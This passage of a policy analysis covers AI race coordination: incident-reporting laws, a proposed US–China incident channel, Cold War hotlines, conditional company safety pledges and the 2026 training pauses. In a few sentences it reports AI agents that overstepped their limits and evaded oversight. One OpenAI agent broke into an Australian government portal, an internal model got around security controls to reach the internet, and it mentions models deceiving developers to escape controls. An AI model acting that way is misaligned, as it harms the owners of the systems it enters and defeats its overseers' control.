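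Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would accept these drawbacks. If both governments believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, their situation would be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, though each would still have to be sure that the other believed it too. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

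They therefore suggest a gradual route. The two governments would begin with limited declarations about their chips and research into verification. Later they would exchange confidential lists of data centres and tell each other before starting the largest training runs. These steps would reveal much less than inspections, and each government could compare what it was told with what its own intelligence services had found.

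## Notifying rivals and governments

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments tell each other before starting their largest training runs, which would give rivals notice of an advance before it happened. Developers and governments may also need to report an incident, or the discovery that a model has a dangerous capability. These messages need different recipients, because not everyone who hears of a danger can act on it.

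Incidents require the fastest notification. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The victim of such a break-in needs to know within hours so that it can block the agent and avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

Others may need to know about a dangerous capability before it has harmed anyone. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software need time to fix it before attackers get a similar model. Other AI developers need to know too, so they can test their own models for the same ability.

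A rival can use notice of a coming advance only to change its own plans, which may mean holding back or speeding up, because there is no flaw for it to repair.

| Message | Who has to tell whom | How fast | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident has happened | Developers tell the European Commission and California, and from January 2027 New York | 24 hours to 15 days | Limit the damage and warn others |
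| A model has a dangerous capability | Developers tell the Commission under a voluntary code, and California if the risk comes from internal use | Around release in the EU; usually every three months in California | Fix weak systems and test similar models |
| A large advance is coming | Developers tell the Commission when a model will pass a computing threshold | Two weeks | Change its own plans |

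None of these rules obliges a developer to tell a rival anything.

### Laws that inform governments

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training ends. But OpenAI probably passed the threshold with GPT-4, and every frontier model triggers a notice, so the notices don't show which models are capability jumps. The Commission publishes a list of these models but leaves out trade secrets, so rivals learn little from it about what the models can do.

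The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report: two days after a company learns of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach or the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time they release the model.

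California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can also count if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the Australian one might therefore not qualify.

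SB 53 is more useful for unreleased models. Large developers must send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. On that schedule, California could have learned about a model like Mythos while it was still inside the company, but rivals would not have, because the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. From 2027, the office will publish information about incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

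New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The federal government has fewer rights to information than these two states. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety test results and plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law now specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. They add that the White House Accord does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for notification.

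Confidential reporting makes sense because a public account of a break-in could help the next attacker, and companies might describe their failures less frankly if competitors could read about them. However, a developer with the same weakness may not hear of it unless a government or the affected company decides to pass on a warning.

### What companies tell one another

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI. The agreement covers flaws that others could exploit, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It therefore deals with two of the three messages but does not oblige anyone to announce a coming advance.

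Members share this information in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic used the agreement to warn its rivals about Mythos before discussing it publicly in April 2026. The agreement also leaves out Chinese developers, the rivals that most worry the US government.

OpenAI then went further in its direct contacts with competitors. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competing companies have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison works best for incidents, because an airline can help its competitors avoid a crash by reporting a faulty part without telling them which routes it will open next year.

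The same distinction matters for AI companies because antitrust law forbids competitors to collude. Sharing news of a cyberattack has an obvious safety purpose, but swapping release dates or research plans could look like an attempt to limit competition. Lehane argued that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption first. Kitson also describes a Senate proposal for a limited exemption covering data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would protect companies that shared warnings about misuse, but apparently not those that told each other about a coming model.

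A company that finds a dangerous capability also has to decide whom to warn. Joe O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS proposed a system for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). The system adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately before telling the public.

1. A finder, such as a developer or an outside researcher, discovers that a model has a capability that could threaten public safety or national security.
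2. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, which acts as a clearing house. Some reports would be voluntary, and the law could make others compulsory.
3. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes them to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to analyse or reduce the danger.
4. The defenders act before the capability spreads.

Suppose a developer finds that its model can help design a toxin that current screening would miss. The coordinator could warn the companies that make DNA to order, so that they could update their screening. It could also ask other developers to test their models. Neither group would need to know the technique that made the model so capable.

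Open-weight models trail the leading models by only about four to seven months, so a developer that waits two months before warning others may use up a third to a half of the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a similar model.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos was close to this kind of disclosure but had no coordinator. In April 2026 the company gave access to the model to a group of companies that included Google, one of its main rivals, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic chose the recipients itself, whereas a coordinator could have included organisations that were not its partners. O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States, so it would not settle what to tell the Chinese government.

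### The US–China channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reported the proposal in *Bessent* after Bessent's talks with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed.

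The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", said the next exchange would be in November, and described a channel "for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text did not mention an agreement on the name.

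A communication channel lets one government warn the other, but neither text requires it to. That omission matters more than the difference in names. The published wording also drops the link to national security in Bessent's proposal without adding another definition.

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Exchanging testing methods could help both countries find dangerous capabilities, but it would not oblige either to reveal what its tests found.

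Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's state news agency, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship and carry out their earlier agreements, according to *Доналд Тръмп*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

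The main result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out, he gave no details. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how even the military understanding would work.

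These accounts of the summit give no opening date for the incident channel and no rules for using it. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked before the summit whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The answers would determine who had to be on call, such as security services for a stolen model or financial regulators for a market crash.

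The risk of an intrusion by an AI agent is the strongest reason to have a channel. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. A call might prevent retaliation, but only if the receiver believed it, and a government whose own hackers had been caught could also blame a runaway agent. The caller would therefore have to send evidence, such as the agent's logs, and show that it had stopped the agent.

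The caller would first have to know what had happened. Lee and Hedlin argue that American and Chinese companies do not currently supply the information needed to use the channel. A fast phone line between two capitals is not much use if a company has 15 days to report an incident to a state office in California. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive such reports, but it is not a regulator and cannot require companies to submit them.

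China's government has more authority over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several bodies, including the internet regulator and the industry, planning and science ministries. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the country's most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which have no power to demand company records. An official in Beijing who received an American warning might therefore need another agency to order an inspection and outside experts to interpret the results.

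Chinese developers' open-weight models make this harder. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it knows much less about how people use the model. If someone in a third country turned a Chinese model into an agent that attacked an American power company, the developer and the Chinese government might both be unaware of it.

Even a well-run incident channel would miss most capability jumps, since having a model like Mythos is not an incident. A Chinese company that trained a model far ahead of its rivals would have nothing to report either. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump had more room to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead. If so, the talks could become harder to sustain after a Chinese jump, when the United States would most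 want them.

### The record of hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. The US and Soviet governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried typed messages, which leave less room for misunderstanding than speech, and operators tested it every hour.

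American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. The Soviet Union could see the aircraft moving but not why, so he used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly have to explain why an agent found inside a foreign network was there.

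A hotline delivers messages quickly but doesn't guarantee that they are true. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, an explanation Carter publicly called false.

The United States and the Soviet Union went beyond a hotline in May 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that the two governments had agreed to create a year earlier. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices.

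| | What prompts a message | Deadline | Who receives it | Can the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | A leader's decision | None | The other leader | Sometimes |
| 1988 agreement | A planned missile launch | 24 hours before launch | A permanently staffed centre | Yes, with satellites and radar |
| US–China AI channel | An "incident", undefined | None published | Not announced | Depends on the evidence sent |

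Countries have kept giving notice of missile launches partly because they lose little by it. The other side's satellites would detect the launch anyway, and an unannounced launch could look like an attack. The notice also reveals little about how the missile works. But a rival may never see a training run. Notice of one resembles the notice of warship building that naval treaties required between the world wars, and a rival would have to check it with methods such as Shavit's.

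A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway and took it for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A similar failure could happen in China, where oversight of AI is divided, or in the United States, where a company reports to a state government that may not tell the federal government.

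Military hotlines with China have a worse record. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, said such hotlines had "rung in an empty room". China refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

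Part of the reason may be that Chinese officials cannot say much in a crisis until the leadership settles on a position. Beijing has also cut off military contacts to show displeasure. In August 2022, it cancelled several sets of talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. An AI channel that depended on good relations could therefore fail in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

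But China does give notice of some missile launches. It agreed with Russia in 2009 to exchange launch notices, and it gave the United States some warning before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024. These messages were planned in advance and did not require anyone to admit a mistake. An AI channel would probably be more likely to work if technical staff regularly used it for minor matters before anyone had to send a serious warning.

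### Whether notice of an advance would backfire

A developer might reasonably fear that announcing a large advance would invite theft, because foreign spies would learn which company's weights were most worth stealing. If the announcement raised the chance of a successful theft by five percentage points, and a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the expected loss would be about 11 days of that lead. The wider harm could be greater, because the thief might run the model without its safeguards.

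Spies already know that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are worthwhile targets, so a notice may add little risk for those companies. It would add more for a company that nobody had considered a serious competitor. A developer could also secure its weights before sending the notice.

The concern that notification could speed up the race is harder to answer. Early notice of Gemini 3, for example, could have given OpenAI a reason to declare its "code red" sooner. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities is most dangerous when rivals are closely matched and each would hate to lose. Both conditions fit the leading American companies, and possibly the two governments.

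A notice need not describe the advance in detail. Lee and Hedlin describe an emerging framework from the developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and the safety organisation Concordia. It sorts models into green (safe to publish in full), yellow (staged or restricted release) and red (held back for review). A developer could report that it had a red model without giving its test scores or explaining how it was built. Companies could send such notices through an evaluator that works with all of them, but two governments would find it much harder to agree on a go-between.

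Such a notice would still tell rivals that they were behind, which helps only if they have already agreed to hold back. In the repeated game, shortening the detection lag from two months to two weeks raises the highest tolerable monthly chance of a decisive win from 29% to 75%, but entirely by deterring breaches of a shared limit. Without such a limit, the notice only gives rivals an earlier start on catching up. Warnings about incidents and dangerous capabilities are useful even between rivals that are still racing, because they help the receiver protect itself.

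## Company pledges that depend on what rivals do

Several frontier AI developers have published commitments that depend on what their rivals do. Some promise to help rivals or hold back if the rivals meet a condition, while others let a company weaken its own safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

### Promises to help or hold back

The oldest of these pledges is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. OpenAI feared that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed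 within two years.

OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough, how close it was to AGI and whether it was ahead. The leading American companies are now so close together that OpenAI could easily conclude that OpenAI was ahead. If Anthropic had made the same promise and also believed itself ahead, neither company would stop. In a later statement of principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The passage doesn't specify what would start such a period or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

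Anthropic made its own pledge to slow down in June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic would never have to keep it, because the pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too, and at least one would always refuse.

Another Anthropic promise, part of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns safeguards rather than speed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. This puts Amodei's "race to the top" in writing, but Anthropic need not copy a precaution that would cost it much more than its present ones.

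### Permission to weaken safeguards

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on models that could cause severe harm, has allowed the company to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and determine that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The company's leaders approve or reject recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

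Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. But there is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan a biological attack, safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and may still drive customers away.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose two companies have safeguards that rate 8 on a ten-point scale, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could both lower theirs to 5. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for the others. Each of the two could truthfully say that its own cut added little to the risk the third had created, but if many companies made such cuts, the total added risk could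 be large.

Google DeepMind used looser wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this passage contains no promise of an announcement or a minimum standard.

Anthropic's position has changed more. A footnote in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without comparable protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic reasoned that some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because falling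 behind would itself be bad for safety. Anthropic also turned a security standard, meant to withstand most routine operations by the best state hackers, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads among American companies usually last only weeks, so Anthropic could be exempt from pausing most of the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

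| Policy | Trigger | Judge | Action | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is about to reach AGI first | OpenAI | Stop competing and help | No requirement |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, with board oversight | May weaken safeguards, but must stay above the rival's level | Must announce the change |
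| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind | May decline to adopt them | No requirement |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | A rival has better safeguards at similar cost | Anthropic | Must match them | Risk reports |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Anthropic | Need not pause | Risk reports |

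Each of these clauses leaves the decision to the company that made the pledge, even though that company must judge rivals whose best models and safeguards it may never have seen.

### Why everyone can end up waiting

Suppose companies A, B and C are racing, and each promises to slow down once both of the others have. All three will keep racing without breaking their promises. The same would happen if each needed only one other company to slow down first. The deadlock can end if one company slows down without waiting for the others. For example, if B promises to slow down once one company has, and C once two have, then A slowing down would lead B to do the same, followed by C.

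But going first is expensive. The table extends the prisoner's dilemma used earlier to three companies and shows what one of them gets.

| Other companies holding back | Payoff for holding back | Payoff for racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

Company A's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it slowed down alone. It avoids that risk if all the companies' pledges take effect at the same time. Suppose each of three companies can sign a statement promising to slow down on 1 March if all three have signed by 28 February. If A and B have signed, C gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If either A or B has not signed, the race continues and C gets 1 whether or not it signs. Signing can therefore help a company and never hurts it.

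The example assumes that companies keep their word after 1 March. A company that secretly raced would get 5 instead of 3, so the group would still need verification and penalties. A unanimous trigger also gives every company a veto, which is Tech Trenches' objection to the June pledge.

If any two signatures could start the slowdown, no single company could veto it, but each would want to be the one that stayed out. A and B would get 1.5 each by slowing down together, which is better than the 1 they get in a race. C would get 5 by staying out and only 3 by joining.

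A dangerous test result can also trigger a pause by several developers, so that none has to wait for a rival's goodwill. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that a developer whose model fails pause certain work. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too, and all would resume only after analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place. But a developer whose model fails has a strong reason to hide the result, so one version of the scheme uses a single auditor for all participating companies.

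### Promises that refer to other promises

Game theorists have studied what players can achieve when their promises refer to one another. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz imagined players who each submit a computer program to play a game for them. Each program receives the full text of the others before choosing a move.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical and otherwise races. Both then hold back, and each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else will face a program that races, and so gets at most 1. Restraint is therefore stable even without a second round in which to retaliate. Tennenholtz proved the more general result that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its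 payoff.

Requiring identical text is fragile, because one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs race. Each program could instead predict what the other would do and copy it, but then both would get stuck like the three waiting companies. Each prediction would depend on the other, so neither program would ever finish.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses randomness to keep the programs from simulating each other endlessly. With a small probability, say 5%, each program holds back without simulating the other. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its choice. Sooner or later, one simulated program holds back without simulating another, and every program in the chain copies that choice. A player who raced every time against such a program would get an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, compared with 3 for holding back.

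Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and colleagues' *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) found a similarly wide range of stable outcomes when two players can make conditional commitments but do not have to. These results assume that players know each other's payoffs, which rival developers do not. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) therefore lets players promise to reveal private information if others reveal theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic could exchange perplexity figures this way, each disclosing its own only if the other did too.

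The proofs also assume that everyone can read the promises exactly, that nobody can rewrite a promise after seeing the others, and that promises are carried out automatically. Company policies satisfy none of these conditions. Terms such as "comparable safeguards" and "significant lead" have no precise meaning. Companies can revise their policies, and Anthropic's went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in less than three years. Executives also still have to decide whether to act.

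California's SB 53 makes the policies a little more binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and a $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.

### Penalties only for those who sign

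The theory of program equilibrium leaves out punishment by outsiders because a program cannot break its own rule. Punishment is central to the model in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022), in which two developers race for a large prize. A developer that skips precautions moves s times as fast as one that takes them, but with probability p a disaster wipes out its gains.

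Suppose a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of losing everything it gains. When the prize is much larger than the profits made along the way, two careless developers earn (1 − p)s times as much per unit of time as two careful ones, so both are better off being careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer beats a careful rival to the prize. If developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, carelessness usually spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between these thresholds, developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but they usually aren't.

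When the risk is below 33%, developers in the model are better off going fast, so punishing everyone who skips precautions would leave them worse off. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and punished only those who signed and then broke it. This encouraged safe development in the middle range of risk without holding developers back when the risk was low.

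The model measures success by the developers' own payoff, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable even if the disaster would hurt people outside the race. The model also assumes that breaches are discovered and that someone can punish them. The voluntary pledges of 2026 mostly lacked ways to detect or punish breaches.

### What companies did in the autumn of 2026

The main steps towards restraint that autumn did not rely on conditional clauses. On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that other leaders endorsed it within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the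 direction correct but said the details needed work.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI made a specific promise. Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Anthropic's role matches company A's in the three-company example, and OpenAI's matches company B's. Both had named outside assessors by mid-November, while Google, Meta and SpaceX promised outside scrutiny only through the White House Accord.

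OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, in response to an internal failure and without waiting for rivals to join. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

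Anthropic also acted without waiting for rivals when it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models. Freedom Bunker adds that this pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse.

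The delay went further than Anthropic's written policy seemed to require. In February, the company argued that some security commitments made sense only if rivals matched them. By the end of October, it had given up weeks of training, partly to improve security, though no rival had promised to do the same.

Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models.

| Month in 2026 | Steps towards restraint | Releases |
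|---|---|---|
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators; OpenAI pauses training | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol |
| October | Anthropic brings in METR and tells investors of its training delay | The first of Google's four Gemini 4 models |
| November | OpenAI names its assessors; Anthropic announces its hold on general releases | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon |

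Google said that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google's releases came before Amodei announced the delay, so they were not a response to his announcement. But they came after Hassabis endorsed the case for pacing, and at least one came after 26 October, when Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay.

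A company can release a finished model without breaking a promise to pause training. The release can bring in money for the next model and put pressure on rivals. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

Chinese developers showed no sign of joining in, and Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei had acknowledged that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. If that lead is seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of it. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suspected that American companies had become less worried about China because they had made distillation harder. If so, their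 restraint may depend partly on keeping Chinese companies behind.

### Spreading restraint or a cheap gesture

Some evidence suggests that restraint is spreading. OpenAI copied Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators within hours, and outside organisations have confirmed that they are doing the work. The two leading American companies then each held back training within about two months. OpenAI's pause may even have made Anthropic's delay easier. RogerDearnaley estimates that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the length of Anthropic's delay, in which case Anthropic lost little time relative to its closest rival.

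In September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they were seeking rules that favoured them or trying to influence the election. If Anthropic's delay was real, it is a partial answer to his challenge.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay cost much. Six weeks is shorter than the four months Anthropic held back Mythos, and the products that bring in revenue arrived on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and investors had known about the delay since October. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what the delay cost.

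A commenter called Archimedes, also under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining a set of models and planned to use its computers for their later training anyway, in which case it would have given up almost nothing by delaying. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third, Afterimage, did not expect Amodei to fake one unless superintelligence was only a few months away, because Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain. That matches the theory of repeated games, in which a good reputation is worth less as the end of the game approaches.

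Anthropic probably did delay something, since it told investors so in its prospectus and more than 100 employees know whether they changed jobs. It is much harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by waiting, because outsiders don't know what its computers did instead. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to find out. A rival would find the delay far more convincing if the team publicly confirmed that Anthropic had been ready to start in November and had not started early.

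Anthropic could also lose first place during a six-week delay, because leads among the top models are so short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety work when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. If that is right, Anthropic could not repeat a six-week delay at that point without falling behind. CA23 accepts, though, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

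The practices that have spread most clearly do little to slow a company down. Embedded evaluators, for example, take up staff time and expose a company to criticism, but the company can keep training while they work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by staying near the front to influence others, Anthropic leads them both to copy its safety practices and to race harder. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei admits that a company in second place can also influence others.

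Garwin's proposal for nuclear cuts would have tested whether a rival would reciprocate, but neither pause did. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if the company was not satisfied with its own progress by January. He did not offer to extend it if Google or OpenAI joined in, so they had no new reason to join.

Anthropic could soon make a clearer offer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Anthropic could use it to pledge to slow down further once named rivals had signed the same text, with METR or another outsider as judge, which would give those rivals a definite offer to accept or refuse.

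## Joint pauses and speed limits

A company that writes its own pledge also decides whether a rival's jump has triggered it. A joint rule takes away that choice. When one developer's model fails a test or reaches an agreed level of capability, every participant has to pause, wait or show that its safeguards are good enough.

The best-known call for a joint pause, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, had no trigger of this kind. It asked all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that none could be confident the others would follow.

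### When one failed test stops several companies

*Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's proposal from later that year, instead ties a pause to a failed test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. A developer whose model failed would stop training it, keep it off the market and stop publishing related research. It would also pause work on similar models and restrict access to any it had already released. Other developers would take the same steps with their own similar models.

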